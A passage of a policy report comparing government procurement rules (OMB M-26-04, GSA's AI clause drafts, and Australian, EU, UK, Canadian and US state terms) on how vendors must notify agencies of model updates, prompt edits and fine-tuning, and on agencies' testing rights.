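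The memorandum's reporting requirement may be more useful in practice. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to create a process for staff to report answers that violate the principles. Users noticed Anthropic's serving faults before the company's own tests detected them, and a series of dated staff reports could alert an agency in the same way.

Vought acknowledges that a reseller can supply only what the developer is willing to share, and tells agencies to take this into account. He also tells them to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Both concessions are realistic, but they mean an agency may receive the least information when the supply chain is longest.

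The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable. Agencies also need not apply them to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but should still check those models before use. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Terms already in a contract would presumably survive, but an agency that signed a new contract in 2028 would no longer have OMB's lists to work from.

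### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA published the first draft of its clause on 6 March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places it after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which followed a dispute over limits on military uses of Claude. That background helps explain why the draft barred models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. GSA removed the ban in June.

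The second draft appeared on 17 June. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026) invited comments until 3 August and left open whether GSA would use formal rulemaking or a deviation. GSA chose a class deviation, an authorised departure from its regulations for a class of contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA added the final text to a memorandum, RGO-2026-01, on 28 September. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, could use the text immediately, before it took effect on 19 October.

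The table compares the three versions. The March entries come from GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of the June entries come from *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), but the June periods for successor access come from the law firm PilieroMazza. Zava and Will describe the October text.

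| Subject | March 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a successor before the old model goes | Reasonable effort to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Same periods | Reasonable efforts; same periods |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within 7 days of identifying one | Within 7 days; as soon as practicable if unplanned or caused by a security emergency | Within 7 days of identifying a material one |
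| Advance notice of planned changes | 30 days, for material changes to the disclosed list of AI systems and for new or materially changed providers | 30 days, for any planned material change, including adding or replacing a model | Neither Zava nor Will mentions one |
| Models that another company controls | Contractor answers for the provider's compliance | Separate duties for four roles in the supply chain | Contractor passes on a retirement notice within 5 business days |
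| Government testing | At any time, with the government's own tests; contractor must supply the tools | At any time; government reveals its tests only if it relies on them for action against the contractor | Right kept; contractor uses best efforts to supply the tools |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it; names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma | Contractor must ensure it; lists methods such as prompts and fine-tuning | Mostly removed; reasonable efforts to answer factual questions accurately |

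The March draft's rules on successor access have the same periods and "reasonable effort" wording as June's, although PilieroMazza described June's as lighter. The parties' freedom to bargain did change. Under the March draft, an agency and its contractor could rewrite the change-management paragraph for a particular order, but not the paragraph on government testing, so a vendor in a strong bargaining position could have negotiated the notices away. Pullin and colleagues found no equivalent in June's rules, which required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

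### What happened to advance notice and the list of methods

June's 30-day notice would have been the most useful provision for an agency that wanted to prepare. The triggers listed by the law firm Alston & Bird are adding or replacing a model, changing data protection controls and modifying a system to meet foreign requirements. The firm Venable (2026) also treats the notice as a general duty to report planned material changes in advance.

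GSA may have dropped this duty in October. Zava's summary of the notice provisions in paragraph (i) of the final clause describes successor access, the seven-day notice and the rule for resellers, but no general notice of planned changes. Will's summary doesn't mention one either. Two summaries aren't conclusive, so a contracting officer should check the contract for the duty before relying on a month's warning. If it isn't there, the officer could ask for it as an extra term.

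According to Pullin and colleagues, the list of methods in the June draft was part of the neutrality paragraph. It named the ways a contractor might introduce ideological content: choosing training data, fine-tuning, supplying reference documents, writing system prompts and making other configuration choices. The list did not create a duty to give notice, so even under the June text a contractor could have edited a prompt without telling anyone, provided the edit was neither material nor harmful.

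Will reports that the October clause omits most of the earlier references to the Unbiased AI Principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". It probably omits the list of methods too. Contractors must now use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. Configuration presumably includes the system prompt, so an instruction to give a false answer could still breach the clause, though an instruction about which side of an argument to present first might not.

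Under M-26-04, agencies must still include terms on both principles when they buy a language model, but the October clause deals mainly with the first. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore need to add its own neutrality term. It could use the same term to request the system prompt and updates whenever the prompt changes.

### What commenters wanted and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Robles (2026), in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported that by July contractors thought the draft had improved but needed more work. Many objections concerned data ownership and foreign components, which were larger parts of the clause than change notice. Several other objections directly affected the notice requirement.

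The neutrality duty drew some of the strongest opposition. Will reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the Unbiased AI Principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The June draft had made the duty stricter by deleting "commercial efforts", so that contractors had to ensure neutrality. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that a company that builds on another firm's model cannot guarantee the model's neutrality. This seems right, because auditors with full access to a model can miss a hidden slant, and a reseller usually has much less access.

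BSA, a software industry association, wanted GSA to limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts. GSA adopted "reasonable efforts" but applied the phrase to factual accuracy, and it removed most of the neutrality duty. The revised terms are easier for a reseller to meet. They also give less explanation of "bias", which is still one of the triggers for the seven-day notice.

BSA also asked GSA to revise the change notices. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the June draft had renamed "change management" as "change notification" and added a definition of a material change. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) proposed a risk-based standard instead of the material-change test. There is a good case for this, because a new tone matters less in a tool that formats spreadsheets than in a chatbot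 that advises people facing eviction. But a contractor can judge the risk only if it knows how officials use the product, and possibly nobody knows all the uses of a general chat service.

GSA kept materiality and, if anything, raised the threshold. Will quotes the October trigger as a "material change that materially increases" output bias, or that weakens safeguards or makes answers worse or less truthful. A contractor could read this as requiring both the change and its effect to be material. xAI's 2025 edits to Grok were only a line or two long, so they might not count if someone judged materiality by the size of an edit, despite their effect on the answers. Judging materiality by effect would be more sensible, and an agency could specify this in its order.

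Nvidia's main argument, in the words of its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, was that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship". The June draft had assigned separate duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, as Holland & Knight explained. GSA dropped these four roles in October. The prime contractor, the company that signed with the government, now passes the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

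Nvidia's principle makes sense for privacy, since a company that never receives an agency's files can't leak them, but it works badly for notice of changed values. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a cloud operator, which runs the model on sealed government machines and handles all the data. The developer would then appear to owe no duties under the clause, based on the definitions Wiley gives in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Yet only the developer's staff know what they fine-tuned the model to do, so the operator would have to require notice in its own agreement with the developer.

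At GSA's July listening session, Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specialises in procurement law, proposed a test for deciding when data about the government's use of AI reveals something about the government's work. An article in Lawfare criticised the draft for using the phrase "government usage context" without defining it. The October clause has a definition close to Tillipman's proposal. It limits what vendors may learn from government use of their products, and so indirectly affects how easily they can find faults that arise in that use.

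The October changes mostly reduced contractors' burdens. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that they included changes industry groups had requested, and Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found some commenters relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. However, the October clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft had excluded models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. In most cases, the clause no longer covers a contractor's internal tools. For example, a consultancy that writes a policy report with its own chatbot would not have to tell the agency when the chatbot's model changed.

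### The October clause and a prompt edit

An edit to the system prompt can trigger the seven-day notice, because the duty depends on a change's effects, whether the contractor altered the weights or the prompt. If a line added to the benefits chatbot's system prompt made it leave out hardship exceptions, its answers would be less accurate, and the contractor would have to give notice within seven days of identifying the problem.

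The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm found. This would tell the agency which answers to recheck and the reason for the edit. But the notice might not include the edit's exact wording, because a contractor could describe a new line without quoting it, much as xAI did after the "white genocide" replies.

Vendors would give no notice of many edits. Suppose a vendor tells its model to present a policy's economic costs before its social benefits. Every fact in the answers may remain correct, and the vendor is the first to judge whether the change materially increases bias.

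Zava describes a separate provision on routing, paragraph (f), which requires contractors to give the government summaries of routing decisions through a documented interface, to the extent that the system makes and records those decisions. If the capability doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can work on it and offer an interim substitute. An agency with these records could find out which model answered an applicant, even if it received no warning that the router's rules had changed.

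### The October clause and opinion-directed fine-tuning

The clause is weakest when a developer tries to change a model's opinions. For example, a developer might decide that its model is too favourable to welfare spending and fine-tune it. If the share of answers it considers slanted on its own 200 test questions fell from 20% to 8%, its staff would conclude that they had reduced bias. But staff at the benefits agency could put their 100 contested questions to the same model and find that slanted answers had risen from 3 to 15, because they think the new answers are too hostile to claimants.

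Both sides may be honest, since they have different questions and different ideas of a balanced answer. In the developer's view, the change improved the model, so the contractor owes no notice. Musk also presented his changes to Grok as corrections of a biased model, so the clause might not have led to any notice of the July 2025 edits even if a federal agency had been using the affected version.

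A side effect could reveal such a change. If the fine-tuning also lowered the chatbot's accuracy on eligibility from 94% to 88%, the contractor would probably have to report the loss of performance. The contractor would then have to state the purpose of the change in the notice, and the agency would learn that the developer had been trying to alter the model's views on welfare. But an agency can't count on the training having a side effect that must be reported.

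Requiring notice whenever a model's answers to agreed questions measurably change, in either direction, would solve most of this problem. The vendor would not have to admit to bias, and the agency could decide for itself whether the new answers were acceptable.

### The October clause and a new version

Agencies have the clearest protection when a vendor replaces one named model with another. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to let agencies try the successor and read its documentation while the old model is still running. To do this, the contractor would almost certainly have to tell them that a replacement is coming. So even if GSA removed the general requirement to give notice of planned changes, this provision should still give agencies some warning of most version changes.

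The notice period depends on whether the new version is major or minor, terms the March draft used but did not define. Developers choose their own version numbers, so a company could call a model 5.2 because it was cheaper to train than version 5, or because the marketing department preferred the name, even if the model's political answers had changed a great deal. An agency would do better to agree in advance that any new weights count as a major version.

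Fifteen days is enough for a limited test. Detecting a rise in slanted answers from 10% to 15% takes about 680 answers from each version. At two minutes per answer, one person could grade the new version's answers in about 23 hours. If the agency tested 20 topics separately, it would need a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, which would raise the number of new answers needed to about 1,300 per topic. Grading all 26,000 would take more than 860 hours, or about a dozen people working for the whole period.

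The clause applies when a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, so a vendor might also avoid the evaluation period by retraining a model and keeping its name. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o under the same name in April 2025. People could disagree about whether new weights make a new model or only update the old one. If the retrained model counts as the same model, the agency gets only the seven-day notice, and only if the contractor finds that something got worse.

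Under a separate rule for resellers, when another company controls a model's retirement, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of receiving that company's notice. It must also use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. If a developer emails a reseller on Monday 1 March 2027 that it will redirect a model on 15 March, the reseller can wait until 8 March to tell the agency, which then has a week's notice. If the developer only posts the date in a changelog, the parties may disagree about whether the reseller received notice.

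Five days is a reasonable time for a company to check which customers a retirement affects. But the five-day rule doesn't cover a developer's prompt edits or fine-tuning. For those, the agency depends on the reseller discovering a harmful effect.

### When the seven days begin

The deadline for giving notice of a harmful change runs from the day the contractor identifies it, which may be long after the change took effect. Suppose the developer edits its prompt on 1 March, and the reseller, which tests the benefits chatbot quarterly, finds the effect on 31 May. A notice on 7 June would be on time. By then the edit would have been live for 98 days and the chatbot would have answered about 65,000 questions.

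The clause's privacy rules may lengthen the delay. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which restricts human review of government data to what is strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents. Pullin and colleagues report that limits on human access remained in June. These limits protect citizens' files, and few agencies would want to give them up, but they also prevent a contractor's staff from freely reading the chatbot's conversations to look for bad answers. The contractor is more likely to learn of a fault from its own test questions or from other customers, who may use a different prompt.

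An agency can reduce this problem by sending the contractor examples of bad answers, with personal details removed. Each report would also make it harder for the contractor to say that it had not yet identified the change. The March draft required a formal channel for this feedback.

### The right to test

GSA's clause helps agencies more through testing than through notice. The government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and other factors it chooses. These tests cover the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, including its prompts and filters. Testing the same model on a central platform such as USAi would not cover those prompts and filters.

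This right doesn't depend on the vendor noticing a change or considering it harmful. If the model's slanted answers to the benefits agency rise from 3 to 15 in 100, the agency can see the rise even if the developer thinks the model has improved. The agency needs answers from before the change for comparison, so it should run the first test before launch and the second during the successor's evaluation period.

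Between March and October, the contractor's duty to help weakened from providing tools and interfaces for automated testing to making best efforts to provide them. The change probably matters little for a model with a programming interface. For a "summarise" button inside a case-management system, however, an agency could end up with a right to run thousands of test questions and nobody to build the connection. Zava sensibly advises buyers to try the testing route during a pilot, since they would not learn about the service they will use from a demonstration on another copy of the model. An agency that pays by the token should also settle who pays for the test questions.

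Under the March draft, the government owned its test questions and methods and did not have to show them to anyone. BSA objected to undisclosed government standards and asked for widely available evaluation methods instead. A contractor has a fair complaint if an official announces that its product failed but won't say on which questions, because the contractor then can't correct the fault or show that the grading was wrong.

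Publishing every question would be worse, however, because developers could train their models to pass. The June draft had a good compromise. It let the government keep its tests private until it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. The government could then reveal the questions behind the dispute and replace them. An agency could also publish its grading rules and a few sample questions, and keep the other questions private for monitoring.

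Few agencies will have the staff to do this testing alone. It is hardest to justify for small purchases, since grading a thousand answers may cost more than the subscription. GSA and the testing institute CAISI could run a common set of questions, while each agency adds some about its own work.

### Which contracts have the clause

Contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will. GSA's agreement with xAI dates from September 2025, so an agency using Grok under it would need to check whether anyone has added the clause. GSA planned to include the clause in the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, in an update scheduled for 6 November 2026.

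The clause remains a deviation, which GSA can withdraw without formal rulemaking. In late November Zava said the formal rule was still to come, and GSA had earlier promised another public comment period without giving dates. That period will be a chance to ask GSA to restore advance notice of planned changes, if it has been removed, and to define "major version".

### Defence purchases

The Defense Department buys many models under its own contracts, such as its July 2025 awards to xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The GSA clause does not automatically become part of those contracts. However, it could cover a military office that orders through GSA, because the March draft defined the government as any body entitled to buy through the agency.

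M-26-04 covers military departments but not national security systems. Its disclosure lists might therefore cover an assistant that drafts routine purchasing documents, but not a model that helps commanders plan operations. For national security systems, Vought refers agencies to separate policies, including the department's responsible AI strategy and its directive on autonomous weapons. OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to these systems anyway, but this does not require vendors to report changes.

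Defence policy has put more emphasis on getting new models quickly. In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion in future purchases. The memorandum also called for benchmarks of model objectivity. These could help officials compare products before buying them, but officials would need to rerun them after each update to learn whether a model's answers had shifted.

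There are good reasons for the speed. A newer model may write safer code or make fewer mistakes, and an old one may have security flaws that adversaries already know. But 30 days leaves little time for testing. If a vendor releases a model on 1 March and security staff need two weeks to clear it for a military network, testers have just over two weeks before the deadline. A full 30-day evaluation of the cleared model would finish in mid-April.

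The department could meet its target and still test properly if it added the new model to GenAI.mil without removing the old one. Volunteers could use the new version first, while offices that depend on consistent answers stayed with the version they had tested. Running both models would cost more, and the vendor would have to agree to keep the old one available. A defence contract that requires delivery within 30 days of release should therefore also state how long the previous version must remain in service.

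## Purchasing rules in Europe, Britain, Australia, Canada and US states

Australian agencies have a standard contract that calls for 90 days' notice before a vendor tunes or retrains a model. GSA proposed 30 days in June 2026 but may since have dropped that period. Official texts elsewhere mostly call on vendors to update their documents after certain changes, or leave governments to find out about changes themselves.

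### Ninety days' notice in Australia

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is for Australian public bodies that buy AI as an online service. Pollock (2025), in *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*, reported its release in October 2025. The template lets the seller make "Continuous Modifications", which include product changes, tuning, retraining on new data, upgrades and error corrections. At least 90 days before a modification takes effect, the seller must tell the buyer what is changing, when, and how it may affect the service's performance.

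This duty applies whatever the size of the change and whether or not it causes harm, so a developer could not avoid it by deciding that its fine-tuning had reduced bias. An edit to a system prompt is very probably a modification of the product, although this part of the template doesn't mention system prompts. Vendors also can't rely on looser standard terms, because the template gives no effect to terms that users accept by clicking "I agree".

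Acceptance tests are optional, but if the contract includes them, a modified service must pass the same tests as the original. If the buyer decides that a change has materially reduced what the service can do or made it unfit for its purpose, it can demand a repair plan. If the repair fails, the buyer can end the contract. Under the GSA clause, by contrast, the contractor judges first whether a change did harm. The benefits agency could write "even-handed answers on contested questions" into the contract's statement of purpose, which would make a new slant grounds for complaint.

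Few resellers could meet the 90-day period, though. Anthropic retired a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. A reseller bound by the Australian clause should have told its customers by 1 September, four weeks before Anthropic announced the retirement and probably before the recommended replacement was on sale.

The clause also has no exception for emergencies. Taken literally, it would have kept Anthropic's 100-word limit in place for another 90 days. But a different clause requires sellers to repair faults within a few days (five business days by default under one set of Australian government terms). To avoid the conflict, a vendor might call an update "preventative maintenance", which the template covers separately and without a notice period.

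A drafting error gives vendors another way to avoid giving notice. The notice clause lists retraining among the changes it covers, but the schedule of definitions excludes "Retraining", capitalised but undefined. An agency should win a dispute over this, since the template's main terms take priority over its schedules, but deleting the exclusion before signing would be easier.

The template comes closest to a right to refuse in its rules on the underlying model. The seller may use only a model that the specification names or that the agency has approved in writing. If the specification names one dated version, the agency can veto the replacement, at least on paper. If it names only a product family, the seller needs approval mainly for changes that break stated requirements, such as the model's country of origin, its ownership or where it processes data. An agency that withholds approval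 can terminate the contract, but that doesn't keep the old model running. An optional clause, available for customised systems but not for off-the-shelf services, requires the seller to maintain a chosen number of earlier versions, log the main differences between them and go back to one on request.

The fairness terms cover discrimination and harm but don't mention political neutrality. The whole template is guidance, so agencies can cut the 90 days to 30 or leave the clause out.

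An earlier set of Australian clauses deals with sellers that use AI in their own work. The Commonwealth published them on 17 March 2025, according to *Legal update no. 327* (2025) from AGS, the government's own lawyers. The seller must notify the buyer and "obtain the Buyer's prior written approval for such use", as quoted by DDG. This would cover a consultancy that drafts a policy report with a chatbot, a case the GSA clause mostly leaves out. But the approval is for using an AI system, so a new version of an approved chatbot might not need new approval.

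JWS (2025) objects that these clauses take too little account of the buyer's role, since the buyer often supplies the data that goes into the system. The point applies to change notices too. If the benefits agency edits its own rulebook, the chatbot's answers change and the vendor has nothing to report. The agency therefore needs a log of its own edits before it blames the vendor for a change.

### The European Union's model clauses

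The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contain no advance notice period. They come from a working document that the Commission does not treat as its official position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding, and they apply to a supplier only if a public buyer puts them in a contract.

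After a "Substantial Modification", the clauses require the supplier to repeat its conformity assessment (its check that the system meets the requirements), update the technical documentation and instructions, and "subsequently" give them to the buyer. A Substantial Modification is a change after delivery that the supplier did not plan for in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the clauses or alters the purpose for which the supplier assessed it. After such a change, the buyer may also carry out an audit in addition to the one it can hold each year, and normally pays for it unless the audit finds a breach.

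The exception for planned changes is new. Under the European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), any change that affected compliance counted as a Substantial Modification. A supplier can now list "replacement of the underlying model" in its first assessment and argue that no later replacement is a Substantial Modification. The current clauses reduce this risk somewhat by requiring the supplier to describe planned changes and how it will keep the system compliant in documents the buyer receives at delivery. An official who reads those documents closely could object to an open-ended plan before the system goes live.

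Whether a change affects compliance depends on what the buyer wrote at the start. The clauses leave the required accuracy to an annex that is blank except for an instruction to fill it in. If the benefits agency enters "94% correct on our 400 eligibility questions", a new model that scores 88% breaks a requirement. If the agency enters something vague, the supplier can say that nothing has changed. Before the EU adopted its AI Act, Sanchez-Graells argued more broadly in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that buyers hoping for ready-made terms would be disappointed until somebody developed a library of worked-out annexes.

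The clauses cover fine-tuning indirectly, because their data rules apply to any data the supplier uses during the contract that may affect how the system works. The supplier must also look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. A trained-in bias against rent control would probably fall outside these categories. System prompts are not among the items the supplier must document, although a general duty to describe "any relevant change" over the system's life could cover an important edit to one.

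Many government chatbots would not need the high-risk version of the clauses. The AI Act treats software that assesses people's eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains the rules probably isn't. For such systems, the European Commission offers a lighter set of clauses that buyers can adapt (*Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*). Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* notes that the light set has a simpler definition of Substantial Modification.

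### Who receives documents under the AI Act

The AI Act, unlike the model clauses, is binding law. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to keep up-to-date documentation for regulators, who can request it, and a separate set for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

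A government that merely uses a model is in neither group. The Act calls it a deployer, meaning a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, while the second set of documents goes to "providers" of AI systems. Three ways of buying the same model give different results:

- If officials use the developer's own chat product, the developer is the provider and the agency has no claim to the documents under Article 53.
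- If a reseller builds the model into its own product, the reseller can get the documents, but Article 53 doesn't require it to pass them on.
- If the agency builds a chatbot through the programming interface and launches it under its own name, the agency is itself a provider and can ask the developer directly.

The benefits agency might be in the last position even though a reseller did the work, because the Act defines a provider to include a body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. Providers also have duties under the Act, so an agency may not want to claim that status just to get better paperwork.

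Under Article 53, the developer has to keep the documents current and make them available, but it doesn't have to notify even a provider when they change, let alone beforehand. The set for companies covers matters such as the model's tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and the type and origin of its training data. Only the set for regulators covers what the developer designed the model to optimise for. A developer could therefore disclose the aim of opinion-directed fine-tuning to the EU's AI Office, if the office asked, without telling any customer.

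The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer that fine-tunes its model should update the documents. As a rough rule, a reseller that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Training on the few dozen examples that can shift a model's political answers would use a tiny fraction of that.

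Developers that sign the transparency chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to update their documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documentation for ten years. The old documentation could help someone investigating an old decision. Developers also agree to respond within 14 days, in most cases, to requests from companies that build on the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

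The Act has further rules for high-risk systems, including a requirement that providers give deployers instructions. Most of these rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, so an agency should check the date before relying on them. The proposal did not change the start date of the documentation duties in Article 53.

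### Duties on the government in Britain and Canada

Under British guidance, departments question suppliers about AI mostly before a contract begins. The UK Government's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023), also known as Procurement Policy Note 017, suggests that departments ask bidders whether they used AI to write the tender and whether AI is part of the service. The government updated the note in February 2025. The sample questions are optional, and departments may not score the answers. A software supplier could truthfully say that its service does not include AI, win the contract and add an AI "summarise" button a month later, and the note would not require it to correct its answer.

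The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* tell purchasing staff to use their "commercial judgement" in choosing contract terms for AI. The UK Government also prepared the AI Playbook, a handbook for civil servants, with contributions from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others. The Playbook recommends full testing before launch and regular checks afterwards, according to DWF's *UK Government launches new AI Playbook*. But it is advice to officials and puts no duty on vendors.

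The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard does create a duty, but again it falls on departments. Central government bodies must publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The record describes the tool and its model, and the department should update it after a significant change. If a record names a model and the developer then redirects requests for that model to a newer one, the record becomes wrong, and the department can correct it only if someone tells it about the switch. Departments therefore have a good reason to demand notice from vendors, but the standard doesn't require vendors to give it.

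Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the same gap. It binds most federal departments when they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. A department has to assess the system's likely impact before using it, publish the results, and review the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. A successor model that does the same job for the same people may not trigger a review, even if it weighs evidence differently. The directive might not cover the benefits chatbot if it only gives general information.

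The directive is stronger on access than on notice. A department that buys proprietary software must secure the right to examine and test it, including released versions, for purposes such as an audit or a court case. The original 2019 text also required departments to obtain every released version. That was reasonable for software that ran on a department's own computers, but few developers of leading language models would hand over the weights. A department could instead ask the vendor to preserve each version and let auditors run it. It would have to write that into the contract, along with any duty to give notice, because the directive applies to departments, not their suppliers. Canada also keeps a list of prequalified AI suppliers, but prequalification doesn't determine what a supplier must report once it has a contract.

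Australia has rules for agencies as well as its contract template. Since 15 December 2025, its policy has required an accountable officer and an internal register entry for each use of AI, and has introduced impact assessments (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). It would be sensible for contracts to name the accountable officer as the recipient of change notices, since cloud companies often send them to technical staff. The state of Victoria's *Navigating AI procurement* (Buying for Victoria) suggests reviewing risks such as bias and "model drift" periodically, for example every quarter, and using the contract to make suppliers address them.

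### California, Texas and the cities

California's standard terms for generative AI require a contractor to notify the state immediately, in writing and on a set form, if its work comes to include generative AI that it has not reported before. If the new technology materially affects a state system, the level of risk or the contractor's performance, the state can order the contractor to stop using it until officials approve it. The GSA clause doesn't give federal agencies this power to refuse new technology.

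The phrase "previously unreported" is unclear. It clearly covers a case-management company that adds its first AI feature, and probably a switch from one developer's model to another's. It is harder to say whether it covers a new version of a model already on the form, and a contractor could reasonably think that a fine-tuned model with the same name needs no new report. A prompt edit almost certainly doesn't count. California could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring a new form whenever the weights change.

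The Texas Department of Information Resources has an AI contract with the reseller Carahsoft that lets Carahsoft change or add to its products only at the department's discretion and within the scope of the original request for offers. The department can therefore decide whether Carahsoft may add a new product, but it is less clear that a developer's update to a listed product counts as a change to Carahsoft's offerings.

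Cities and counties can use templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José helped to start in 2023. Vendors fill in the coalition's factsheet to describe a product, including its training data and how they update it. The agency can compare the completed factsheet with the system's later behaviour, but the factsheet only describes the system as it was on one date unless the contract requires the vendor to revise it. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists the coalition's template vendor agreement among several sets of model terms that buyers can use.

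The coalition has several hundred member agencies, which is weak evidence that its terms bind vendors. A member can attend meetings and still sign a vendor's standard contract, or copy the coalition's clauses and then weaken them in negotiation. Interviews with city buyers are better evidence of what vendors accept.

| Instrument | What triggers a duty | When | Does it bind the vendor? | Prompts, fine-tuning or values |
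|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, contract template | Any product change, tuning, retraining, upgrade or correction | 90 days before | Once in a contract | Tuning, retraining and discrimination; not prompt edits or political views |
| EU, high-risk model clauses | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Afterwards; no fixed period | Once in a contract | Training data and some kinds of bias; not prompts |
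| EU, AI Act Article 53 | Documentation no longer current | No fixed period | Yes, by law, but for the benefit of regulators and companies that build on the model | Training data; design aims for regulators only |
| EU, code of practice | New version, or a request for information | 14 days for most requests | Only developers that sign | As Article 53 |
| Britain, Policy Note 017 | Questions at tender stage | Before award | No | No |
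| Britain, AI Playbook | None for vendors | Regular checks by departments | No | Monitoring only |
| Britain, transparency standard | Significant change to a tool | Department updates its record afterwards | No; binds departments | Describes the model |
| Canada, automated decisions directive | Change in functionality or scope | Department reviews its assessment | No; binds departments | Bias testing by departments |
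| California, generative AI terms | AI not previously reported | Immediately | Once in a contract | No |
| Texas, Carahsoft contract | Change to the products on offer | Before the change | Yes | No |
| GovAI Coalition factsheet | Whatever the contract specifies | Whatever the contract specifies | Once in a contract | Training data, bias and update procedure |

### When a new model could require a new tender

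European governments have a separate reason to want advance notice. If a public contract changes too much after the award, the buyer may have to hold a new competition. The rule protects companies that lost the original tender, or never entered it, if the winner would otherwise deliver something quite different. EU procurement law calls such a change a "substantial modification". The Commission's AI clauses use the same phrase but apply a different test, so a model's failure to meet its accuracy target does not necessarily alter the contract, which can also change substantially for reasons unrelated to the model.

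Under Article 72 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a change is substantial if it makes the contract materially different in character. This test grew out of a 2008 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice known as *pressetext*. Substantial changes include new conditions that would have attracted other bidders or let a different one win, a shift in the economic balance in the contractor's favour that the contract didn't provide for, and a considerable extension of scope.

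Replacing a model often changes nothing in the contract. If the benefits agency bought "a chat service that answers eligibility questions with at least 94% accuracy", the vendor can meet that description with successive models. If the agency bought access to one named version, a replacement alters what the parties agreed. The change still may not be substantial when the same developer supplies a better successor at the same price, since it is hard to identify a losing bidder that would have won on the changed terms.

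Other replacements are riskier. Suppose the tender accepted only models that could run on the agency's own computers, which ruled out most large developers. If the winner later moves the service to a model on a developer's machines, the excluded companies can say that they would have bid on those terms. Switching to a cheaper model can also be risky. Suppose the agency pays a reseller €10 per million tokens, and the reseller pays the developer €6. If the reseller switches to a model that costs it €2, its margin doubles from €4 to €8 while the agency pays the same. A competitor could argue that the economic balance has shifted in the reseller's favour, particularly if the contract named the more expensive model.

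A change in a model's political slant does not fit this test well. It might meet the test if the agency had scored bidders on even-handedness and then agreed to relax that requirement, because another bidder could have won under the looser terms. If the requirement stays and the new model fails it, the vendor is in breach and the agency does not need to run a new tender.

The directive also permits changes worth less than 10% of the original price of a goods or services contract and less than the EU's general thresholds, provided the contract keeps its overall nature. Lawyers could disagree about how to measure the value of a model swap when the price stays the same, though it might seem to be zero. The safest route is a review clause in the original tender documents, which must state clearly, precisely and unequivocally which changes it allows and under what conditions. The Commission's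 AI clauses define the system as including "any new versions thereof", which helps but is probably too vague on its own. A better clause would name the conditions, for example that the successor passes the agency's tests, costs no more and processes data in the same places.

The rule applies even to changes made as a practical compromise. In *Finn Frogne* (2016), the Danish state bought a communications system for its emergency services, ran into difficulties and settled with the supplier for a much smaller delivery. The Court of Justice held that such a settlement could require a new tender unless the original documents had allowed for it. An agency that accepts a more limited replacement because the developer retired the promised model could face a similar argument.

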